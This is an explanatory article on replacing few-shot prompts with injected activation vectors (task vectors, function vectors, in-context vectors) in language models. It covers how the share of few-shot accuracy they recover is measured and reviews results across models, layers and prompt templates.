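# How much of few-shot prompted behavior a single injected vector recovers

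## What does it mean to replace a few-shot prompt with one vector?

Few-shot prompting shows a language model a task by example. The user writes a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and the model, which predicts how a text continues, fills in the answer. Given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a capable model continues with "small". Given only "big →", it has little evidence of what the task is, because the arrow could also indicate a French translation or a synonym. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in both cases, and only the text differs. Researchers call the ability to pick up a task this way in-context learning (ICL).

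In 2023 several groups of researchers found that they could often replace the examples in a prompt with a single vector. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each piece of the text at each stage. A researcher can copy one vector from a run that had the examples, insert it into a run on "big →" alone, and often get "small" as the output. How much of the few-shot performance this recovers depends heavily on the task. It is harder to determine what the result implies about how models normally use examples.

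### Inside the model

The solved cases in a few-shot prompt are its demonstrations, the new input is the query, and the arrow is the separator. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses "few-shot" to mean as many demonstrations as fit into the model's input, typically 10 to 100. "Zero-shot" means no demonstrations, only an instruction in ordinary language and the query. Experiments with vectors often leave out the instruction too, so their zero-shot prompt contains only the query and the separator and doesn't specify the task.

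A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For simplicity, we treat each word, arrow and comma in the running example as one token. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model has one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. LLaMA 7B, a Meta model used in the early experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is 4,096 numbers long.

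A layer does not compute a hidden state from scratch. It adds to the one below. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step for the last token as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The term m_ℓ comes from a multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms each token's state separately, and a_{ℓj} is the contribution of the layer's j-th attention head. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones and brings in a weighted average of vectors from those positions, so later tokens don't influence earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

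In the running example the final token is the third arrow. Whatever the demonstrations contribute to the answer has to reach that arrow through attention heads, and there are a great many of them. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split the output u of any one head into two parts:

u = w u′ + b

The vector u′ is the output the head would have with the demonstration tokens masked out, w is the fraction of the head's attention that falls outside the demonstrations, and b is what the head brings in from them. The identity is exact and holds at every head in every layer. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the demonstrations enter the hidden states of the final arrow at 1,024 separate points, and those of "big" at another 1,024.

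### Overwriting one hidden state

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) replaced all of this information flow with one vector. The procedure works as follows on the running example.

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, up → down, early →". The word "early" is a dummy query, whose answer nobody needs.
2. Copy the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L. This vector, θ, is the task vector.
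3. Start a new run on "big →" alone.
4. When the new run has completed layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with θ.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and take the token that the model predicts next.

If θ holds what the demonstrations conveyed about the task, the model predicts "small". In the new run, "big" still passes through all the layers, but its hidden states are computed without the demonstrations. The arrow only provides a position for θ. Hendel and colleagues point out that any other token would work, because step 4 overwrites whatever the first L layers computed there.

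The dummy query prevents θ from containing the answer to the real query. If step 1 used "big" itself, the arrow's hidden state at layer L might already contain some or all of the answer "small", because the arrow takes in information from the query as well as the demonstrations in the first L layers. The injection would then only copy that answer from one run to another. With "early" in the prompt, any answer stored at the arrow would be "late". If the new run still yields "small", θ must have supplied something about finding opposites in general. Hendel and colleagues also tried the more direct method of blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but performance was poor.

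Running the real query alone guards against a different leak. If the demonstrations were still in the prompt, the layers after L could attend to them directly, and we couldn't tell whether θ produced the behavior. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) include both precautions in their definition in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They write the prediction as M(P_query; τ), where the model M runs on a prompt containing only the query, with an inserted vector τ taken from a prompt that never contained that query. They call this procedure task vector prompting.

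To choose the layer L, Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a separate set of examples and kept the one with the highest accuracy, which was at a similar intermediate depth in all their models. This fits the idea that the model needs some layers to gather information from the demonstrations at the arrow's position, and some layers afterwards to apply it to "big". All their tasks had single-token answers, so one overwrite was enough. On average, it preserved about 80 to 90 percent of few-shot accuracy.

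### Adding to hidden states

Two other methods from about the same time add a vector to the model's activations, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite them.

| | Task vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | one hidden state from a few-shot run | average outputs of a few attention heads over many few-shot runs | hidden states from separate runs on inputs and outputs |
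| Operation | replaces | adds | adds |
| Position | the separator | the last token | every token |
| Layers | one | one | all |

Todd and colleagues built their function vector from the outputs of attention heads. To find the heads that matter most, they corrupted prompts so that inputs and outputs no longer matched ("hot → down, up → cold"), restored one head at a time to its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, they kept the ten with the largest effect across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on prompts that demonstrate the task. They add this vector to the last token's hidden state at one layer, about a third of the way through the model. They need no dummy query because averaging over many prompts with different queries removes most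 of the information about any single query.

Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed in-context vectors in 2023, and they build them without a few-shot prompt. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how they feed the model each input and its output separately, such as "hot" in one run and "cold" in another. They join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. Principal component analysis, which finds the main direction in which a set of vectors varies, then extracts a single direction of change from input to output. Yang and colleagues note that the method was meant more for alignment tasks in natural language, such as changing the style of a text, than for finding a word's opposite. The resulting vector is also much larger than the others. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, it would have 32 slices of 4,096 numbers,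 one for each layer. During injection, every token receives the same push, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the method's weak results in their comparison to this.

Overwriting the arrow's hidden state with θ erases all the information about "big" gathered there, so later layers have to retrieve it again from the token "big" itself. Adding a function vector preserves that information, but the vector then has to work alongside whatever else the state contains, including any tendency to predict a different continuation.

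Todd and colleagues use antonyms to show that an added function vector must trigger computation in later layers, and can't simply be a fixed step from each word to its opposite. If adding v to the vector for "hot" gave the vector for "cold", then adding v to "cold" would have to give "hot" again. Adding v twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero, and "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector. Yet one nonzero function vector does make the model produce antonyms, so the layers after the injection must do the conversion. Consistent with this, the vector has almost no effect when they add it in the last layers, where little computation remains.

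Papers use these names differently. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) also calls the task vector a "function vector". *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used "task vector" to mean a model's weights after further training on a task minus its weights before. That vector alters the model itself, whereas the vectors described here alter only the activations of a particular run.

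### The one-vector hypothesis

Hendel and colleagues meant their procedure as a test of a general claim about in-context learning, which they write as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The left side is ordinary few-shot prompting, where T([S, x]) is the output of the model T on a prompt that joins the demonstrations S and the query x. The right side splits the same computation into two stages. The "learning algorithm" A turns the demonstrations into a vector θ = A(S) without using the query. The "rule application" f then produces the output from the query and θ without using the demonstrations directly. In the proposed implementation, the first L layers compute A at the arrow, and f is the model's processing of the query once θ is in place.

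The equation comes from statistical learning theory, where learning means choosing one function from a family. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the family is h(x; θ) = θ · x. Training selects the numbers in θ, and the training data is no longer needed afterwards. The hypothesis is that ICL works the same way, with the demonstrations as training data, the hidden state θ as the parameters, and the rest of the model as the family of functions. ICL could instead have worked like a nearest-neighbor method, which compares each new query with the stored examples and copies the answer of the closest one, so it needs the examples whenever a query arrives. A model that worked like this would respond to "big" by finding the most similar demonstration, and a summary of the demonstrations made before the query arrived would be a poor substitute for them.

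It would be surprising if the equation held for language models, because nothing in their design enforces it. At the arrow token, the model can attend to the query from the first layer on, so A could depend on x as well as S. The layers after L can still attend to the demonstrations, so f could depend on S directly. Hendel and colleagues call A's independence from x and f's independence from S "not trivial".

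The hypothesis also implies a remarkable amount of compression. The two demonstrations in the running example take up eight tokens, including commas, which produce 256 hidden states across the layers of LLaMA 7B, all available to the attention heads. A hundred demonstrations of the same length would produce 12,800. Under the hypothesis, a single state of 4,096 numbers replaces all of these states, however many there are, and has to work for any query that follows. This is why the claim is also called a one-vector bottleneck.

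A successful injection shows that the later layers can produce the right answer from θ and the query, but not that they rely on θ when the demonstrations are still in the prompt. In that case, they could get the same answer directly from the demonstrations.

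## How is the recovered share measured?

Any claim about recovery rests on three accuracies: the model's accuracy without demonstrations (A_zero), with them (A_few), and with the vector in their place (A_vec). Researchers combine them in two ways:

accuracy ratio = A_vec / A_few

recovered share = (A_vec − A_zero) / (A_few − A_zero)

The accuracy ratio divides the model's accuracy with the vector by its few-shot accuracy. The recovered share first subtracts the model's accuracy with neither demonstrations nor vector from both numbers. It is 0 percent when the vector leaves accuracy unchanged and 100 percent when accuracy with the vector matches few-shot accuracy. The 80 to 90 percent that Hendel and colleagues report is an accuracy ratio.

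### When the two measures disagree

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) tested task vectors on eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as sorting news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy was 63.48 percent zero-shot, 82.66 percent with up to 30 demonstrations, and 70.75 percent with the task vector.

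accuracy ratio = 70.75 / 82.66 = 86%

recovered share = (70.75 − 63.48) / (82.66 − 63.48) = 7.27 / 19.18 = 38%

An accuracy ratio of 86 percent overstates how much the vector recovered, because an injection with no effect would still have reached 77 percent (63.48 / 82.66). The demonstrations raised accuracy by about 19 points, and the vector raised it by about 7.

The two measures are linked by a simple identity. If z is the zero-shot accuracy divided by the few-shot accuracy, then

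accuracy ratio = z + (1 − z) × recovered share

The accuracy ratio equals the recovered share when z is 0, but when z is close to 1 it is high even for a useless vector. On the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, z is small, so the choice of measure makes little difference. Their average accuracy for LLaMA 13B is 15 percent zero-shot, 87 percent few-shot and 79 percent with the vector, which gives an accuracy ratio of 91 percent and a recovered share of 90 percent.

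### When demonstrations barely help

The recovered share can be misleading on tasks where demonstrations barely help, because it divides by the gain from demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-level mathematics problems. The model solved 27.60 percent zero-shot, 28.80 percent with eight demonstrations and 26.00 percent with a task vector. Demonstrations raised accuracy by 1.20 points and the task vector lowered it by 1.60, so the recovered share is −1.60 / 1.20, or −133 percent.

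In whole problems, those scores are 138, 144 and 130, so the denominator is six problems. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is larger than the entire gain. With such a small denominator, the recovered share varies erratically between methods on the same test. The model solved 141 problems with a function vector, a recovered share of 50 percent, and 159 with a conceptor, a method that multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, for a share of 350 percent.

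When demonstrations lower accuracy, even the sign of the recovered share is misleading. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Llama-3.2-3B answered 52 correctly zero-shot, 48 with demonstrations and 51 with a task vector. The task vector lowered the score by one and demonstrations lowered it by four, so the recovered share is (−1) / (−4), or +25 percent, even though the vector made the model less accurate. With an in-context vector the model answered 61 correctly, nine more than zero-shot, but the recovered share is 9 / (−4), or −225 percent.

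| Test and model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Task vector | Accuracy ratio | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 short tasks, LLaMA 13B | 14.9 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 91% | 90% |
| Eight classification sets, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.48 | 82.66 | 70.75 | 86% | 38% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.60 | 28.80 | 26.00 | 90% | −133% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Llama-3.2-3B | 26.26 | 24.24 | 25.76 | 106% | 25% |

In the last two rows neither percentage is informative, and the plain differences in accuracy are the better summary.

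Small denominators can also distort averages. For LLaMA-2-7B, an older model, the average accuracies of Kwon and colleagues give a recovered share of 35 percent, but computing a share for each of the eight datasets and then averaging gives 27 percent. The dataset on whether a sentence is subjective or objective has a share of −100 percent, because demonstrations improve accuracy there by less than three points. Another, on hate speech, has a share of +163 percent. Averaging the accuracies first is safer, although it gives more weight to tasks where demonstrations help most.

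### Choices that move the number

The recovered share depends on how many demonstrations the few-shot prompt contains. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), zero-shot accuracy on factual-knowledge tasks was 6.60 percent, and a task vector raised it to 63.30 percent. Few-shot accuracy was 61.80 percent with one demonstration, 70.30 percent with two and 77.60 percent with three. The vector therefore recovered 103 percent of the accuracy gain from one demonstration, 89 percent of the gain from two and 80 percent of the gain from three.

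Adding demonstrations can improve few-shot prompting without improving the vector built from them. When Kwon and colleagues went from 10 demonstrations to 50 on Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot accuracy rose from 81.77 to 84.97 percent, while task vector accuracy fell slightly, from 69.95 to 69.35 percent. The recovered share therefore fell from 35 to 27 percent.

Todd and colleagues score only the queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Few-shot accuracy on this subset is therefore 100 percent, so the accuracy with the vector equals the accuracy ratio. GPT-J averaged 5.5 percent zero-shot and 57.5 percent with a function vector across six tasks, a recovered share of 55 percent. The filter limits the test to behavior that the demonstrations produce, but it discards every query that the model gets right with the vector and wrong with the demonstrations.

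Todd and colleagues report that vector accuracy is about the same without the filter. The recovered share would still change, because few-shot accuracy on the full set of queries is below 100 percent. If it were 80 percent and the other two figures did not change, the share would rise from 55 to 70 percent.

A model has dozens of layers, and picking the one that scores best on the test queries would inflate the result, since some layer will do well partly by luck. Hendel and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer on a separate set of examples, and Todd and colleagues leave little room for it by using a fixed depth. Kwon and colleagues choose the layer for each task using 32 extra labeled examples, so the task vector depends on about 60 labeled examples, while the few-shot prompt it is compared with uses about 30. Extra data can help. When Kwon and colleagues let the task vector method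 draw on 256 labeled queries, its average accuracy rose from 70.75 to 72.32 percent and its recovered share from 38 to 46 percent.

Xiong and colleagues choose the layer at which the vector gives the highest probability to the outputs that the model itself produced with demonstrations. They do not use correct answers, so this choice favors the layer that best reproduces few-shot behavior, including its mistakes.

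The zero-shot baseline needs the most care, because a score near zero can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the prompt doesn't specify the task. In one test by Xiong and colleagues, the model has to capitalize a row of letters, but the zero-shot prompt contains only the word "Input", the letters, and the word "Output". Qwen3-8B scored 0 percent on this prompt and 100 percent with eight demonstrations. The model can evidently capitalize letters, and a one-line instruction would probably have raised the baseline a great deal. A vector that restores performance on this test may therefore only identify the task.

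Format can affect the score even when the question makes the task clear. For mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues take the model's answer from the text after "The answer is", a phrase that ends every demonstration. A zero-shot run could reach the right number but be marked wrong because it didn't write the phrase. Some of the gain from demonstrations, and some of what a vector recovers, may therefore come from the model writing the phrase.

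For classification tasks, Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the model always gives a valid answer. This helps explain their high zero-shot scores, because guessing between two equally common labels gets half the answers right.

The recovered share can vary a lot with the choice of baseline. Todd and colleagues use their prompts with mismatched inputs and outputs as a second baseline. These prompts still show the format and the kind of word to produce. GPT-J scored 39.1 percent on them, and the function vector raised this to 90.8 percent. Because the filter fixes few-shot accuracy at 100 percent, the recovered share is 85 percent, compared with 55 percent from the bare query for the same six tasks and method.

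Even the punctuation of the prompt can change the recovered share. Xiong and colleagues translated single English words into French with three templates, building and testing each vector in the same template. For Qwen3-8B, few-shot accuracy barely changed, at 69 percent with "Input" and "Output", 68 percent with "Q" and "A", and 66 percent with an arrow. Task vector accuracy was 49, 33 and 5 percent. Since zero-shot accuracy was 0 percent throughout, the recovered shares were 72, 48 and 7 percent. The best template also depends on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the arrow gave the highest task vector accuracy, 54 percent, and "Input" and "Output" the lowest, 30 percent. A figure measured with a single template may therefore be high or low because of that template.

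### Comparing whole distributions

Accuracy records only whether the model's answer is right. Suppose a few-shot run and a vector run each answer 70 percent of queries correctly. The recovered share is 100 percent, but the runs may have succeeded on different queries, with as few as 40 percent of all queries right in both. Accuracy can also miss errors later in an answer. When the correct answer has several tokens, Todd et al. and Kwon et al. check only the first.

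Kwon and colleagues propose a measure that compares the model's probabilities in the two runs, which they call d_NTP, for the discrepancy in next-token probability:

d_NTP = average over queries x of D_KL( P_few(· | x) ‖ P_vec(· | x) )

P_few and P_vec are the probabilities that the model gives to each label in the few-shot run and the vector run, rescaled so that the labels' probabilities add up to 1. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

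D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_c P(c) ln( P(c) / Q(c) )

The sum runs over the labels c. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the labels that are likely in the few-shot run become less likely in the vector run.

Consider a film review with two possible labels, "positive" and "negative". The few-shot run gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and the vector run gives it 0.6. The divergence is

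0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

Two further invented reviews show how this differs from comparing answers.

| Review | P("positive"), few-shot | P("positive"), vector | Same answer? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | 0.226 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.45 | no | 0.453 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.001 |

Over these three reviews, d_NTP is 0.227. The lost confidence on the first review adds far more to it than the shift on the third, although only the third has a changed answer. The few-shot run was almost undecided on the third review, so a small shift in probability was enough to flip the label.

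Kwon and colleagues tested whether d_NTP tracks accuracy across four datasets, two models and four ways of building a vector, using 20 random sets of demonstrations for each combination. Within each combination, sets with a lower d_NTP tended to give higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than −0.6. A correlation of −0.6 accounts for 36 percent of the variation in accuracy, so d_NTP is useful for estimating accuracy but a poor substitute for measuring it.

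Differences between methods can be much larger. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding one fixed vector at the last layer gave a d_NTP of 0.694 and an average accuracy of 55.72 percent, which is below zero-shot accuracy. A linear task vector, computed separately for each query using a fixed matrix, gave a d_NTP of 0.147 and an average accuracy of about 75 percent.

d_NTP has the advantage of requiring no correct answers for the test queries, but this also means it can't distinguish good few-shot behavior from bad. If demonstrations lead the model to a wrong label, a vector that corrects the error scores worse than one that reproduces it, which gets a perfect 0. Because d_NTP compares only the permitted labels, it also ignores any probability the model gives to other words. With the vector injected, the model could put nearly all its probability on an irrelevant word and still have a low d_NTP if the labels'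 probabilities kept their relative proportions.

Xiong and colleagues use a fraction of the same form as the recovered share, but with log-probabilities instead of accuracies. They apply it to their own method, which adjusts attention heads at many layers and token positions. They take text that the model wrote with demonstrations in its prompt and measure how much the full set of adjustments raises the text's log-probability. They then switch off the adjustments at one position in one layer and compute what fraction of the gain remains. This measure works for answers of many tokens and detects changes too small to alter an answer. Its denominator, the gain from the full set, still varies greatly between examples, so they rank positions within each example before combining the results.

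### Marks for open-ended answers

A request such as "write a polite refusal" has no single correct answer, so researchers can have a second language model, the judge, score each answer, as they do for QuiteAFew, a dataset of open-ended tasks. The formula for the recovered share then uses the average scores. If the zero-shot answers average 4 out of 10, the few-shot answers 8 and the vector answers 6, the share is 50 percent.

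The 50 percent figure assumes that the step from 4 to 6 represents as much improvement as the step from 6 to 8, but a judge's marks may not be evenly spaced. The accuracy ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting one from every mark changes the ratio from 6/8 (75 percent) to 5/7 (71 percent) but leaves the recovered share at 50 percent.

A vector can also raise the judge's scores without producing the demonstrated behavior, for example by making answers longer or more fluent. A single score for overall quality can't separate these effects. Comparing a sample of the scores with human ratings helps, as does a second test in which the judge checks only whether the answer follows the demonstrated pattern.

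### What a report of recovery should state

A reader can check a claim of recovery, and compare it with others, if the report gives:

- the zero-shot, few-shot and vector scores for each task, with the number of test queries and the variation between sets of demonstrations;
- the exact zero-shot prompt, including whether it states the task, and the rule for scoring answers;
- the number of demonstrations in the few-shot prompt and the number behind the vector;
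- how the researchers chose the layer, and how many extra labeled examples this took;
- any filter on the queries, with unfiltered results alongside.

Readers can compute both measures from the zero-shot, few-shot and vector scores. When the gain from demonstrations on a task is negative or within sampling error of zero, the report should give the difference between the vector and zero-shot scores and omit the recovered share.

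## How much does one vector recover on word-to-word tasks?

On word-to-word tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, one vector often recovers most of what the demonstrations add. In the first task vector experiments, it recovered between 80 and 90 percent on average. In later tests on newer models, the share ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the method, the model and the wording of the prompt.

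### Task vectors in 2023

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on three LLaMA models, three models from the open Pythia family, and GPT-J. The models had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters (the values learned in training). Across the models, zero-shot accuracy was only 10 to 20 percent, and the task vector kept about 80 to 90 percent of few-shot accuracy. The results for LLaMA 13B, averaged by type of task, were as follows.

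| Type of task | Example | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Task vector | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and lists (6 tasks) | a → b | 20.0 | 89.3 | 82.0 | 89% |
| Translation (4) | bonjour → hello | 18.5 | 81.5 | 69.5 | 81% |
| Word forms and antonyms (4) | go → going | 11.0 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 97% |
| Facts (4) | France → Paris | 7.5 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 89% |

Results on individual tasks vary more than these averages. The vector recovered 62 percent of the gain on translation from French to English and 64 percent on naming the previous letter of the alphabet. On naming the next letter, the vector reached 100 percent accuracy, compared with 94 percent for the demonstrations. Every few-shot and vector accuracy for this model is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 test queries per task, so a gap of a few points on one task means little.

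Some gaps are too large to be noise. GPT-J converted capital letters to lowercase perfectly with demonstrations, but only 46 percent of the time with the vector. The smallest Pythia model translated 76 percent of English words into Spanish with demonstrations, 26 percent with the vector and 10 percent with neither, so the recovered share was 24 percent. From Spanish to English, the share was 92 percent. Pythia's training text is mostly English, so the model may be biased towards English words, which the vector would have to overcome when the answer should be Spanish.

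### Function vectors in 2023

Todd and colleagues reported averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals. Their filter on queries makes few-shot accuracy 100 percent throughout. They added each vector in two settings, the bare query and a prompt whose ten demonstrations had shuffled outputs.

| Model | Bare query | With vector | Recovered share | Shuffled outputs | With vector | Recovered share |
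|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 55% | 39.1 | 90.8 | 85% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 54% | 32.5 | 90.7 | 86% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 82% | 52.3 | 96.5 | 93% |

On 34 other tasks, adding the vector to a bare query gave an accuracy of 46.1 percent for GPT-J and 74.2 percent for Llama 2 70B. Adding it to prompts with shuffled outputs gave 80.4 and 93.0 percent, respectively. The six main tasks were therefore somewhat easier than these 34.

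GPT-J's accuracy also varies widely between tasks. In a separate run on bare queries, the function vector gave 83 percent accuracy on capitals, 71 on capitalization, 48 on antonyms, 47 on plurals, 45 on French and 20 on past tenses. It had little effect on four of the additional tasks, including finding synonyms and naming an athlete's sport.

Accuracy misses cases where the vector makes the right answer more likely but the model still answers incorrectly. With the French vector added, GPT-J mistranslated "wolf", but the vector had made the first token of "loup", the correct translation, roughly 500 times more likely.

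Making typical answers more likely accounts for part of the function vector's effect on some tasks, but the vector also contains other information. Converted directly into next-token probabilities, the vector for capitals gives high probability to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that gave the same top 100 tokens the same relative probabilities. The substitute scored 58 percent on capitals, against 83 for the real vector, but only 5 percent on antonyms and 5 on French. When they matched the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead, the scores rose to 40 percent on antonyms and 42 on French but fell to 29 on capitals.

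### New templates and ordinary sentences

GPT-J's function vectors transfer to new prompt formats with some loss of accuracy, and the loss varies a lot between templates. Todd and colleagues extracted the vectors from prompts in a "Q:" and "A:" format and tested them in 20 other templates. Adding the vectors raised average accuracy on bare queries from 6.2 to 40.0 percent, compared with 57.5 percent in the original format. With shuffled demonstrations, accuracy rose from 32.3 to 76.2 percent.

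They also put the query word into ordinary sentences, such as 'The word "x", means', and let GPT-J continue. In the five sentences they tried with the antonym vector, the model produced the antonym in 46 to 68 percent of cases, compared with at most 3 percent without the vector. The other tasks showed similar gains.

| Task | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0–3 | 46–68 |
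| Capitalization | 4–13 | 76–98 |
| Plurals | 0 | 36–83 |
| Past tenses | 0–1 | 16–67 |
| English to French | 0 | 19–51 |
| Capitals of countries | 4–23 | 57–72 |

These figures are the lowest and highest accuracy across the sentences, and they come from a more lenient test than the earlier figures. An answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens (ten for capitals), and the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote. This may be why past tenses did better in most sentences than on the bare query. For each of the first five tasks in the table, the lowest or second-lowest accuracy with the vector came from a sentence that would naturally continue with something other than the answer. For example, "When I think of x, I usually" would normally be followed by a verb, and accuracy on the French task was 19 percent with that sentence.

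Although its demonstrations were all single words, the French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French for the rest of the sentence after translating the word.

### Why adding a whole hidden state worked so badly

Before building function vectors, Todd and colleagues tried something closer to a task vector. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many few-shot prompts and added the average to the same token in a zero-shot run. This raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 5.5 to 9.5 percent. Hendel and colleagues also used the last token's hidden states, in an experiment that looks nearly identical, but they recovered most of the few-shot gain.

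The choice of model can't explain the gap, because Hendel and colleagues also tested GPT-J, which scored 68 percent on antonyms and 72 percent on capitals with their task vector. Scoring doesn't explain it either, because the first-token check and the query filter that Todd and colleagues used both make a high score easier to reach.

The choice of layer explains part of the difference. Todd and colleagues measured the 9.5 percent at layer 9 of 28, which they had fixed in advance because it suited function vectors, while Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer. At layer 12, adding the averaged state gave 24.3 percent on antonyms, still far below 68 percent. This is well above 9.5 percent, although that figure is an average over six tasks.

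Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the operation. A hidden state at the last token contains much more than the task. It also encodes, for example, that the token is a separator and that an answer should follow. Suppose we write the zero-shot state as c + q, where c is this common content and q is whatever the model has inferred from the query alone, and write the averaged few-shot state as c + t, where t is the task. Then

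replacing gives c + t

adding gives 2c + q + t

Each layer rescales a hidden state before using it, so the second copy of c shrinks the relative weight of t. Addition also keeps the term q, including any tendency towards a wrong answer, which replacement would remove from the state. GPT-J, for example, often repeats the query, outputting "December" when given "December" alone.

Two further results fit this account. A function vector contains only the outputs of ten attention heads, so it should carry much less of c. Adding it at the same layer of the same model gave 57.5 percent. When the prompt had shuffled demonstrations, adding the averaged hidden state raised accuracy from 39.1 to 79.5 percent. The existing state already pointed to the right kind of answer in that case, so t had less to overcome. The account remains an inference, because neither group changed the operation while keeping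 the layer, template and test queries fixed.

### Which layers work

For task vectors, accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer. Hendel and colleagues found similar accuracy curves across layers in all seven models, though the models range from 28 to 60 layers. Function vectors work best when injected in the early and middle layers, and their effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through GPT-J. The drop comes around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues found the steepest drop in the largest models.

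Both methods fail when the vector is injected at a late layer, because few layers remain to apply the task to the query. They differ at early layers because the vectors are made differently. A task vector is copied from the same layer it is injected into, so an early one contains little information from the demonstrations. A function vector contains the same head outputs, mostly from the middle of the model, whichever layer it is injected into.

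Accuracy depends less on the layer when the query contains the answer, as when the model must pick the one fruit from a list of animals. On most such tasks, GPT-J's accuracy with a function vector barely changed from layer to layer.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether it matters that all of a function vector's head outputs are added at one layer. They instead added each head's average output at that head's own layer. On most of the six tasks, GPT-J did about as well as with the usual vector at its best layer, though it did worse on French and better on past tenses.

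Injecting at a fixed depth of one third can still fail badly on another model. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, repeated the function vector experiments on newer models and also built vectors from written instructions instead of demonstrations. In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20 to above 50 percent. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not trained further to follow instructions, both kinds of vector did poorly at one third depth. Choosing the best layer raised accuracy in this model and the others. A low recovered share at a fixed layer may therefore be due more to the choice of layer than to the vector.

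### Newer models

In a more recent comparison on word-to-word tasks, Xiong and colleagues tested instruction-trained Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their translation task is turning single English words into French, and their "linguistic" task is forming plurals, including rare ones such as "seminomata". A third task, Uppercase, is capitalizing a row of 5 to 12 letters, so its answer is longer than one word. With eight demonstrations, the models scored 66 to 71 percent on translation, 73 to 83 percent on plurals and 100 percent on Uppercase. Without demonstrations, they scored zero or close to it, except that Llama-3.1-8B got 11 percent of plurals right.

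The recovered shares are:

| Model | Translation: task vector | Translation: function vector | Plurals: task vector | Plurals: function vector | Uppercase: task vector | Uppercase: function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 0% | 67% | 24% | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 53% | 78% | 65% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 60% | 93% | 83% | 87% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 90% | 89% | 73% | 88% | 51% |

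Each task has 128 test queries, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about four points, or roughly six points of recovered share on translation. Many differences in the table are much larger. Neither method is better in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B, the function vector is better for translation and much worse for Uppercase.

On translation with Qwen3-4B, the function vector recovered nothing, while the task vector recovered 63 percent. The state at the last token must therefore contain usable information about translation that the function vector did not capture or deliver. One possible cause is the choice of heads. Xiong and colleagues used a single set of 20 heads for each model. That set worked well on Uppercase, but translation may depend on other heads.

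Scores on Uppercase may be high partly because the model can follow the pattern in its own output once it has capitalized the first letter or two, so the vector may only have to get it started. The vector recovers a much smaller share on sequence tasks that are harder to continue, such as writing the letters in reverse order.

In-context vectors recovered between −1 and 2 percent on each of the three tasks. Xiong and colleagues then tuned the vectors' strength for translation and plurals, but this made no real difference.

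The template affects translation in the other three models as well as in Qwen3-8B. The task vector's recovered shares are:

| Model | "Input" and "Output" | "Q" and "A" | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72% | 48% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 73% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 98% | 97% |

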